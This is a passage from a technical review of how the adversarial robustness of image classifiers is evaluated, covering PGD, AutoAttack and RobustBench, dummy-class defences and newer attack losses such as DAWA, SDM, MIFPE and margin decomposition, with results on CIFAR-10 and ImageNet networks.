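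The defence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a milder case. It adds a small module called A3 to an adversarially trained network. The module scales down the activations, the numbers passed between layers, by amounts that depend on their size. K-winners-take-all had failed because it selects activations in jumps, so Gonçalves and colleagues designed a smooth mask. They also ran three checks based on Athalye and colleagues' list. Accuracy under PGD fell as the number of steps rose from 1 to 200 and as the budget rose from 2/255 to 64/255. A black-box attack was weaker than the white-box attacks.

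A3 passed all three checks, but its benefit still appeared larger under PGD than it was. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's set of four attacks.

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training only | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| trained with A3, module switched off for the test | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
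| trained with A3, module on | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

A3 appears to add 9.5 points under PGD but adds only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Compared with the middle row, switching the module on at test time raises accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD and by 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the 8.1-point gain therefore comes from PGD performing poorly against the module, although training with the module does seem to have made the network somewhat more robust.

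The checks missed this because they are designed to detect attacks that fail completely. An attack that is only partly hindered still improves with more steps and a larger budget. Between 20 and 100 steps, accuracy under PGD fell by 1.65 points with A3 and by 1.61 without it, so this check did not single out the network with A3. The third check compared the black-box attack with AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks rather than with the PGD run that produced the 57.01%. Gonçalves and colleagues report no attack designed for A3, so even 47.28% may be too high.

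### Was PGD too old, or misapplied?

In most of these failures, PGD or something very close to it also produced the lower accuracy figure, so they don't show that PGD was simply out of date by 2018. PGD reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 0% once Uesato and colleagues applied it to the whole system. BPDA and EOT change how an attacker computes the gradient, and PGD then uses the result as before. Athalye and colleagues thought the choice of optimiser mattered far less than using an iterative attack at all. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques against the thirteen defences they studied, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

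Sometimes the attack's gradient and loss were fine and only its settings were wrong. Pang and colleagues trained a group of networks to make different predictions from one another, and tested them on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01 with ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues later strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| original PGD settings | 48% |
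| steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

PGD accounts for 41 of the 48 points. The other 7 required a different algorithm, from 2019, which starts at a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. So PGD was enough to show that the defence had failed, but even with good settings it underestimated the extent of the failure.

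k-winners-take-all gives more support to the view that standard PGD has limits. Changing an image by less than 0.1% can make different units win, which makes the logits jump, so the exact gradient at a point says almost nothing about the direction to take over a longer distance. Running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 found adversarial examples mostly by luck. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image. The attack still follows a gradient, but it is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, and they had to plot the loss at very small distances before they knew to smooth it.

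The evidence therefore favours the second explanation, that testers mostly applied PGD to the wrong function or with the wrong settings. Running PGD from a library with its default settings can still be an inadequate test, because each defence needed a different correction, usually found by reading the code. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

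## AutoAttack and the retesting of published defences

Many of the faults that Tramèr and colleagues found in published tests were routine, such as steps that were too small or a loss that did not suit the network. An automated test can avoid such faults without knowing how the defence works. In March 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without tuning. They had noticed that even papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines could overstate robustness. They thought this was because every existing test needed adjusting for each new defence.

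### What was wrong with ordinary PGD

One fault was PGD's fixed step size, since no single size suits every network. PGD also does not adjust to how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising, so its first ten steps are the same whether it runs for ten steps or 1,000.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, causes a different problem because its gradient depends on the scale of the logits. This had made attacks on defensively distilled networks fail, but it can also happen without distillation. Croce and Hein ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues and found that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

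They also criticised most papers for reporting results only for PGD or weaker versions of it, such as FGSM, because misleading gradients could then weaken every attack in the test at once.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The tester chooses only the number of steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start with a step size η of 2ε.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step to a provisional perturbation, u. Then combine this step with the previous one, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and project the result back onto the budget. The second term is the momentum, which keeps the early, very large steps from changing direction too abruptly.
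3. Remember the perturbation with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
5. After halving the step size, go back to the best perturbation and continue from it.

Apart from the clipping of pixel values, the update in the second step is

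u = clip(δ_k + η · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ_k, y)), −ε, ε)

δ_{k+1} = clip(δ_k + 0.75(u − δ_k) + 0.25(δ_k − δ_{k−1}), −ε, ε)

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and if the attack halves it at each of the first four checkpoints, it is down to 1/255 by step 70. The attack therefore searches widely at first and more and more locally later. In a run of 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint comes after step 220, so a longer run also gives the attack more steps to search widely.

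The one-dimensional example used earlier for PGD shows how the rule helps. The margin there was 0.2 − δ + δ², the classifier was wrong between δ = 0.28 and δ = 0.72, and an attack with steps of 0.8 alternated forever between 0 and 0.8. Only every second step raises the loss, which is below the required 75%. At the next checkpoint, Auto-PGD would halve the step to 0.4 and return to the better of the two points, δ = 0.8. The next step leads to δ = 0.4, where the margin is −0.04 and the classifier is wrong. (Momentum, left out here, would have broken the cycle even sooner.)

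Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. On 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of the six on 32. This is a demanding comparison for Auto-PGD, because a tester wouldn't know in advance which of the six to choose. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which PGD did best with steps of 2ε.

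### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Carlini and Wagner's margin loss avoids the saturation of cross-entropy, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme enough scale could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein divided the margin by another difference between logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

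Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the answer is right and is positive when it is wrong. The table shows what happens when the logits in the earlier three-class example change but the answer stays the same.

| Logits | Margin | Cross-entropy | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.17 | −2/3 |
| 400, 200, 100 | 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200/300 = −2/3 |
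| 14, 12, 11 | 2 | 0.17 | −2/3 |

The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and the attack would have no gradient to follow. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which replaces the largest wrong-class logit with that of a chosen wrong class and uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator. This version therefore needs at least four classes.

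The next table gives the average robust accuracy of the 43 networks. The first row is for the version of PGD that most often did best, which used momentum and steps of ε/4.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by more than four points, and changing the step rule lowered it by one or two. A tester who kept ordinary PGD and replaced only cross-entropy would have gained most of the benefit. The two margin-based losses were nearly equal on average, but on individual networks the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than the other and never more than five points better. Later attacks remove the dependence on scale in other ways.

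### FAB and Square Attack

Both versions of Auto-PGD look for a high loss within the budget. The other two members of AutoAttack search differently.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) is a minimum-norm attack. At each step, it uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the true class and another class as a flat surface, then looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches that surface. AutoAttack then checks whether the result fits within the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein included FAB because it seemed to work on some networks with masked gradients. The original version needs gradients for every class at every step, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack aims FAB at one wrong class at a time.

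Square Attack, the random search over square patches that had worked well against Mądry's MNIST network, uses only the classifier's scores. It can therefore succeed where gradients vanish or point the wrong way.

| Attack | What it looks for | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | any wrong answer within the budget | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | each of the nine likeliest wrong classes | 100 steps per class |
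| FAB | the smallest perturbation for each of the nine classes | 100 steps per class |
| Square Attack | any wrong answer within the budget | 5,000 queries |

An image that resists all four attacks undergoes a total of 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. The results below, for one MNIST network and five CIFAR-10 networks, show why Croce and Hein included all four.

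| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
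| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jang and colleagues (MNIST) | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

On Mądry's network, the accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks were within half a point of each other. On k-winners-take-all, whose outputs change in jumps, FAB fooled the network on none of the images it had classified correctly, while Square Attack was the strongest of the four. Pooling also helps when attacks succeed on different images. In the Wang and Zhang row, FAB and Auto-PGD with DLR had nearly equal success rates but succeeded on partly different images, so accuracy under the combined attacks was two points lower than under the better of the two.

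The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of AutoAttack's four attacks. It was at most 12 points behind the best of them on every network, whereas Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind on one.

### What the retest found

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of which appeared at leading conferences. They used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the others from published code.

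Of the 49 classifiers that make no random choices, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The largest drop was from 64.25% to zero, for an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues. But the median drop was about four points. Some of the smallest differences may be due to sampling, because several papers tested on only part of the test set.

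The errors were large enough to reverse rankings. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, Zhang and Xu's had the highest published figure, at 68.7%, and Wang and Zhang's had the second highest, at 66.9%. AutoAttack lowered these to 36.45% and 26.93%, both well below the 44.04% of Mądry's 2017 network.

Several results hardly changed under AutoAttack. The only network whose robust accuracy did not fall was by Qin and colleagues. AutoAttack measured 52.84%, and their paper had reported 52.81%. They had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. A network by Alayrac and colleagues lost 0.27 points, and an ℓ2 network by Ding and colleagues lost 0.09. Ordinary gradient-based attacks had thus produced nearly the same results as AutoAttack where researchers ran them well on networks with usable gradients.

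Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, averaging each gradient over 20 computations. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a small random variation can restore the right answer. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. The largest drop, from 47.6% to 9.92%, was for a model by Grathwohl and colleagues, though Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the reported figures for this group's models from published tables.

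AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but for a few networks a proven lower bound is also available. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier in a way that makes verification easier, and a verifier proved that it classifies at least 93.32% of test images correctly under every perturbation within a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overstates the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. For a small CIFAR-10 network by the same group, RobustBench lists a proven lower bound of 32.24% and an AutoAttack figure of 32.64%. Attacks may be unusually effective at finding adversarial examples for networks trained for verification, so these narrow gaps do not show that AutoAttack is equally accurate on other networks.

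### RobustBench makes it a standard

A retest of this kind soon goes out of date because new defences keep appearing. Since 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard has applied AutoAttack to new submissions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues write in *RobustBench* that each entry needs a public paper, and that the organisers normally run the attacks on the trained network themselves instead of relying on the submitted figures. They run the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. This saves computation and gives the same result as running all four on every image.

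The leaderboard's organisers accept only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, produce outputs that do not depend on random choices, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image. These restrictions exclude most defences with the shattered, stochastic or vanishing gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues say that such defences often make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They concede that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them if a reliable test appears.

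AutoAttack also produces a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the k-winners-take-all network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%, far below the published 52.4%, but running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. For this reason, the leaderboard has one column for the AutoAttack result and another for the lowest accuracy anyone has measured.

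Researchers adopted AutoAttack readily, largely for practical reasons. It has no settings to tune, so a designer cannot weaken it by accident, and it takes about as much computation as the original evaluations of the defences retested in 2020 used on average. Gonçalves and colleagues say it is widely considered the most reliable benchmark of adversarial robustness. For *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones, Bunzel (2026) could take comparable scores for 186 networks directly from RobustBench, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%.

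Common settings also let researchers compare methods whose results differ very little. Pan reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for his method of preventing catastrophic overfitting, 0.46 points more than the strongest fast training method published before it. Such a small difference is meaningful only if AutoAttack overstates both networks' accuracy by nearly the same amount. This is plausible for networks with ordinary adversarial training. Adding a further attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.13 points for the eleven entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard tested this way. On Pan's networks, FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that Auto-PGD had missed.

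In late 2020, the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.87%. By April 2026 it was 73.71%, achieved by a large network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. That network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so attacks can still lower its accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

### A minimum test

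Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense", not as the ultimate attack. The RobustBench organisers ask outsiders to send in results from adaptive attacks. On their home page, they also explain that these can't replace the standard attack because they take a great deal of time and each has to suit a particular defence.

The second entry on the April 2026 leaderboard shows what the standard test can miss. MeanSparse is an operation that researchers add to a finished network to remove small variations in its internal features. The adapted attack in the table still uses Auto-PGD, but with BPDA's approximate gradients. The figures come from RobustBench's leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

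| Original network | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Adapted attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang and colleagues (CIFAR-100) | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to improve all three networks by one to two points. Under the adapted attack, all three score lower than they did without MeanSparse, so there is no evidence that it helps. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest known accuracy, which puts Bartoldson's original network first. Bunzel used the AutoAttack column and named the MeanSparse version the most robust.

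AutoAttack's automatic warning does not catch every such case. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable for k-winners-take-all and for a network containing a differential-equation solver. That network's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under perturbations computed on the network its designers had built it from. RobustBench does not mark the MeanSparse entries this way.

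Some researchers run a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final layer for robust networks, which classifies an image by its distance from typical examples of each class. Wang dropped FAB, cut the gradient-based attacks from 100 steps to 40 and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that this reduced test gives accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. On it, Bartoldson's network scored 74.1% in its original form and 76.4% with the new layer.

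Wang argues that the comparison remains fair because every network faced the same settings. Using the same 2,500 images for each network removes much of the sampling error, which would otherwise be close to one percentage point. But using fewer steps may weaken the attack more on one network than on the other. Wang acknowledges that the new layer makes discontinuous choices that produce misleading gradients, and an attack on such a network may need more steps than usual. Wang also attacked two smoother substitutes for the defended network, which is a better safeguard than equal settings. The 76.4% is still not directly comparable with the 73.71% on the leaderboard.

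### Defences with dummy classes

All the attacks in AutoAttack are designed to raise another class's score above that of the true class. A defence that Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024 exploits this shared objective. In March 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues showed in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* how much this defence inflates AutoAttack's results.

The defence adds K outputs to a classifier with K classes, one "dummy" class for each real one. During training, the network learns to assign unaltered images to their real class and adversarial versions to the matching dummy class. In use, a final rule converts each dummy answer back to the real class, so an image of a cat is classified correctly if either "cat" or "dummy cat" has the highest score.

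An ordinary attack lowers the logit of the true class relative to the highest of the others, and training has made the dummy class the easiest one to raise. Suppose the attack reaches a point where the logit is 1 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". The margin of "cat" is 1 − 5 = −4, which looks like a clear success, but the final rule converts the answer back to "cat". To fool the classifier, an attack has to make a different quantity negative:

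max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − largest logit of any other class

At this point it is still 5 − 2 = 3. Square Attack does not help because it also optimises the usual objective. AutoAttack's component attacks use different search methods, but their objectives are too similar.

DAWA is a form of PGD with momentum and a new loss. It adds a cross-entropy term for the true class to one for its dummy class, with weights α and 1 − α:

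α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_{y+K})))

The constant c controls how sharply the weight shifts to whichever of the two logits is higher. With c = 2, close to the best value in one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, α is about 0.0003 in the example above, so nearly all the weight goes to pushing the image out of "dummy cat". A smooth weight worked better than switching abruptly between the two terms.

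Yu and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 to test three CIFAR-10 networks that combine dummy classes with different adversarial training methods. The longer version of DAWA also tries individual wrong classes.

| Training method, with dummy classes | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 62.71% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
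| MART | 57.81% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 63.80% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

AutoAttack overstated the first network's robust accuracy by at least 29 points. The Carlini–Wagner attack left the same network's accuracy at 73.03%, even higher than under PGD. This fits the explanation, because the Carlini–Wagner loss is the ordinary margin, which most directly rewards raising the dummy class's score. DAWA pushed accuracy below AutoAttack's final figure within three steps, so adversarial examples were easy to find once the loss matched the right goal. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding network's accuracy fell from 25.20% under AutoAttack to 10.55% under the longer version of DAWA.

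These networks are ResNet-18s. In Gonçalves and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training kept 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. The training details differ, but dummy classes probably made the first network less robust than ordinary adversarial training would have.

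## New loss functions that succeed where cross-entropy fails

Dummy classes mislead AutoAttack by changing which answers count as errors, but cross-entropy can mislead an attack even on an ordinary classifier. For example, *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) perturbs a CIFAR-10 image in two ways, both within a budget of 8/255.

| | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
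| Probability of the likeliest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Classifier's answer | right | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy would prefer the first perturbation, which fails, to the second, which succeeds.

### High loss without an error

Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, which often isn't enough to determine whether the classification is correct. With ten classes, the classification is always correct if the loss is below 0.69 and always wrong if the loss is above 2.30, where the true class has less than a tenth of the probability. Between those values, correctness depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the upper limit rises to 6.91.

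The gradient of cross-entropy shows why an attack can end up in this range:

∇ₓL = sum over wrong classes i of p_i · ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)

The attack tries to raise the scores of all the wrong classes at once, weighting each class by its probability. After the first perturbation, the strongest wrong class has only 29% of the total weight. The other 71% goes to eight lower-scoring classes, and the pixel changes that raise their scores may not raise the score of the strongest one.

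Liu and colleagues measured how often this matters on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On a ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 test images that the Carlini–Wagner attack could fool within the same budget, although PGD's loss on them was 0.105 higher on average. Across networks and comparison attacks, they put the rate at 1.5% to 3% of images. PGD with cross-entropy also succeeds on some images where the Carlini–Wagner attack fails. On a ResNet-34, 1.84% of images fooled the network only under PGD, and 1.57% only under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

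### Sequential Difference Maximization

Liu and colleagues' attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), aims to maximise P_r − P_y, the rival's probability minus the true class's. They argue that an attack on this difference tends to get stuck in local optima, so SDM approaches it in stages:

1. Lower the true class's probability, using −P_y as the loss.
2. Switch to a loss that raises the rival above the true class while pushing down the second-highest probability, then the third-highest, and so on to the fifth. Each stage starts where the previous one ended.
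3. Repeat the whole cycle if steps remain.

While the classifier's answer is still right, the loss for stage n is in essence

(P_r − P_y) / (P_r − P_(n))

where P_(n) is the n-th highest probability. It resembles the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss in AutoAttack, with probabilities in place of logits. After the first perturbation in the example, the third-highest probability is 9.83%, so the loss for n = 3 is −10.01/10.41 = −0.96. Moving 0.4 points of probability from that class to the rival raises it to −0.86, even though the true class's probability, and therefore cross-entropy, stays the same. Once the answer is wrong, the denominator changes form so that the attack keeps pushing the same way.

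Each step is an ordinary signed PGD step. A ten-step run has five stages of two steps each, and a 500-step run has four cycles of five 25-step stages.

The next table gives error rates (100% minus robust accuracy) for ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training. Every attack except AutoAttack used 500 steps in total.

| Training method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM | AutoAttack |
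|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% |
| MART | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% | 55.10% |
| HAT | 46.91% | 50.63% | 47.66% | 52.92% | 53.24% |
| LOAT | 45.10% | 49.28% | 45.96% | 51.04% | 51.39% |

SDM beats Auto-PGD by 1.5 points on the first network and by about five on the other three. But the Auto-PGD figures are close to PGD's, which suggests that Auto-PGD ran with cross-entropy. On those three networks, the margin loss from 2016 already gains most of the five points. An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports an average gain of 2.80 points over Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 1.57 over Auto-PGD with DLR.

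AutoAttack is slightly stronger than SDM on three of these four networks, and its average lead is 0.25 points when the CIFAR-100 results are included. SDM uses 15% to 20% of the computation that AutoAttack does. The reduction was larger on ImageNet, where AutoAttack took 112 hours to attack one large transformer, Swin-L, and reached an error rate of 70.52%, while SDM took about three hours and reached 70.31%.

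SDM is particularly efficient in short runs. On the PGD-trained ResNet-34, ten steps of SDM gave an error rate of 56.87%, slightly higher than PGD reached in 500 steps. An SDM step takes about 10% longer than a PGD step on CIFAR-10.

SDM's advantage shrinks as the budget grows. On the same network, it leads Auto-PGD by 1.40 points at 4/255 and by 0.37 at 12/255. Auto-PGD leads from 16/255 upwards in Liu and colleagues' own results, with 92.93% against 92.63%, although they write that SDM is the strongest attack at every budget. This pattern fits their diagnosis, because a large enough budget lets an attack push the true class's probability below a tenth, and then high cross-entropy does guarantee an error.

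### Rounding errors, or too many rivals?

Another explanation for cross-entropy's failures is floating-point rounding. If the top logit leads the second by more than about 103, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the wrong classes' probabilities to zero and the gradient disappears, as on defensively distilled networks. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, found leads of 5,000 to 25,000 on Atzmon and colleagues' network. On a network trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, the lead stayed below 10, but PGD still overstated robustness. Yu and Xu attribute the overstatement to ordinary rounding, which introduces a small relative error into every gradient.

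Their remedy, the MIFPE loss (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), rescales the logits before computing cross-entropy:

L_MIFPE = cross-entropy of (T · z / Δ), with T = 1

Here Δ is the top logit minus the second, and the program treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. Dividing the logits by Δ always makes the gap between the top two equal to 1. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and so do logits of 400, 200 and 100.

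Yu and Xu ran PGD for 100 steps with each of four losses, keeping all other settings the same. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, with the lowest figure on RobustBench for comparison.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Wong and colleagues | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
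| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |

MIFPE clearly works, but rounding is probably not the main reason. Yu and Xu repeated their tests in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, and the accuracy they measured with ordinary PGD hardly changed. They concluded that higher precision is not a practical remedy, but the result also counts against their explanation. Going from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so if these errors had been weakening PGD, the attack should have become stronger.

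A second effect of the rescaling would explain the gains better. When the lead is below 1, dividing by it spreads the logits further apart, which shifts the gradient's weight towards the rival. For the first perturbation in Liu and colleagues' example, the lead is 0.402, and rescaling raises the rival's share of the weight from 29% to 63%. Hypersphere embedding, a training method that limits the size of the logits, produces very small leads, so plain cross-entropy spreads its weight almost evenly over the wrong classes. MIFPE improves on cross-entropy more for the network trained this way than for any other in the table except Atzmon and colleagues' network, whose gradients vanish.

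Putting all the weight on one rival class may not be ideal either. In another of Yu and Xu's experiments, the attack became stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient. MIFPE also did better than the margin loss on all four networks above, although the difference on Atzmon and colleagues' network was only 0.01 points.

A follow-up from July 2025, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* by Yu, Xu and colleagues, derives the best value of T instead of fixing it at 1. For an attack that has not yet succeeded, the worst-case relative error is

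largest rounding error / |c(1 − p₁) · ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁)|, with c = T/Δ

where z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits and p₁ is the top class's probability after rescaling. The gradient in the denominator does not depend on T, so the best T is the one that makes c(1 − p₁) largest. With two classes, this means maximising T/(1 + e^T), which peaks at T ≈ 1.28. The value there is only 3.5% higher than at T = 1, so there is little left to gain.

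Compared with MIFPE, recomputing T at every step lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and it slightly raised measured accuracy on both ImageNet networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, trained with MMA, measured accuracy was 47.05% with the new loss, while the lowest figure on RobustBench was 39.76%. Better scaling evidently doesn't fix whatever weakens the attack on that network.

### Imbalanced gradients

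In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe a problem that affects even the margin loss, which they found in MMA and other methods. The margin loss, z_r − z_y, increases when an attack raises the rival class's logit or lowers the true class's. If these two goals require opposite changes to a pixel, the attack follows the one with the steeper slope, which can be the wrong one.

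Suppose an attacker can change an image only by varying one number, δ, between −2 and 2. The true class's logit is 3 − δ, capped at 3.5, and a rival class's logit is 2 − 0.8δ. At δ = 0 the classifier is right, by 3 to 2. Increasing δ from there lowers the true logit slightly faster than the rival's, so an attack that follows the gradient of the margin between them moves to δ = 2, where the classifier is still right, by 1 to 0.4. An attack that only raises the rival's logit decreases δ instead. At δ = −2 the rival's logit is 3.6 and the true class's is 3.5, so the classifier is wrong.

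The margin decomposition (MD) attack therefore starts with one term of the margin and then optimizes both together. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either raises the rival class's logit or lowers the true class's, alternating between restarts. The other 80 steps optimize the full margin. In both phases, the step size starts at about 2ε and shrinks to zero. Reversing the order of the phases made the attack weaker.

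Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy for five of them. The last column is for a set of four attacks that keeps AutoAttack's FAB and cross-entropy attacks and replaces the other two with versions of MD.

| Training method | PGD | MD | AutoAttack | Set with MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% | 36.55% |
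| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% | 36.25% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% | 33.84% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.74% | 52.54% | 52.51% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% | 44.45% |

On the first three networks, PGD overstated robustness by 26 to 37 points. More computation would not have exposed the problem, since PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts still left the first network with 70.70% accuracy on 1,000 test images. That network, Zhang and Xu's, had the highest published accuracy in Croce and Hein's retest. All three networks also passed Athalye and colleagues' checks for obfuscated gradients. For instance, PGD beat both FGSM and black-box attacks, and it fooled the networks on every image when the perturbation size was unlimited.

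Attacks on the separate terms directly support the diagnosis. On these three networks, PGD was more successful when it only raised the rival's logit than when it used the full margin. On Mądry and colleagues' network, where the imbalance was small, the full margin worked better.

One cause is label smoothing, a training technique that spreads some of the target probability equally across the wrong classes. It encourages the network to treat all wrong classes alike, so their logits respond only weakly to changes in the image. When Ma and colleagues added it to PGD adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under MD fell from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain was an artefact of testing with PGD.

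A single MD run is not enough for such networks, since it left the first one 8.6 points above AutoAttack's figure. Targeting each wrong class in turn closed most of the gap. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, which is part of AutoAttack, reached 37.53% on that network, and a targeted version of MD reached 37.54%. The full set with MD was at most 0.40 points below AutoAttack on any of the 17.

### How much AutoAttack still misses

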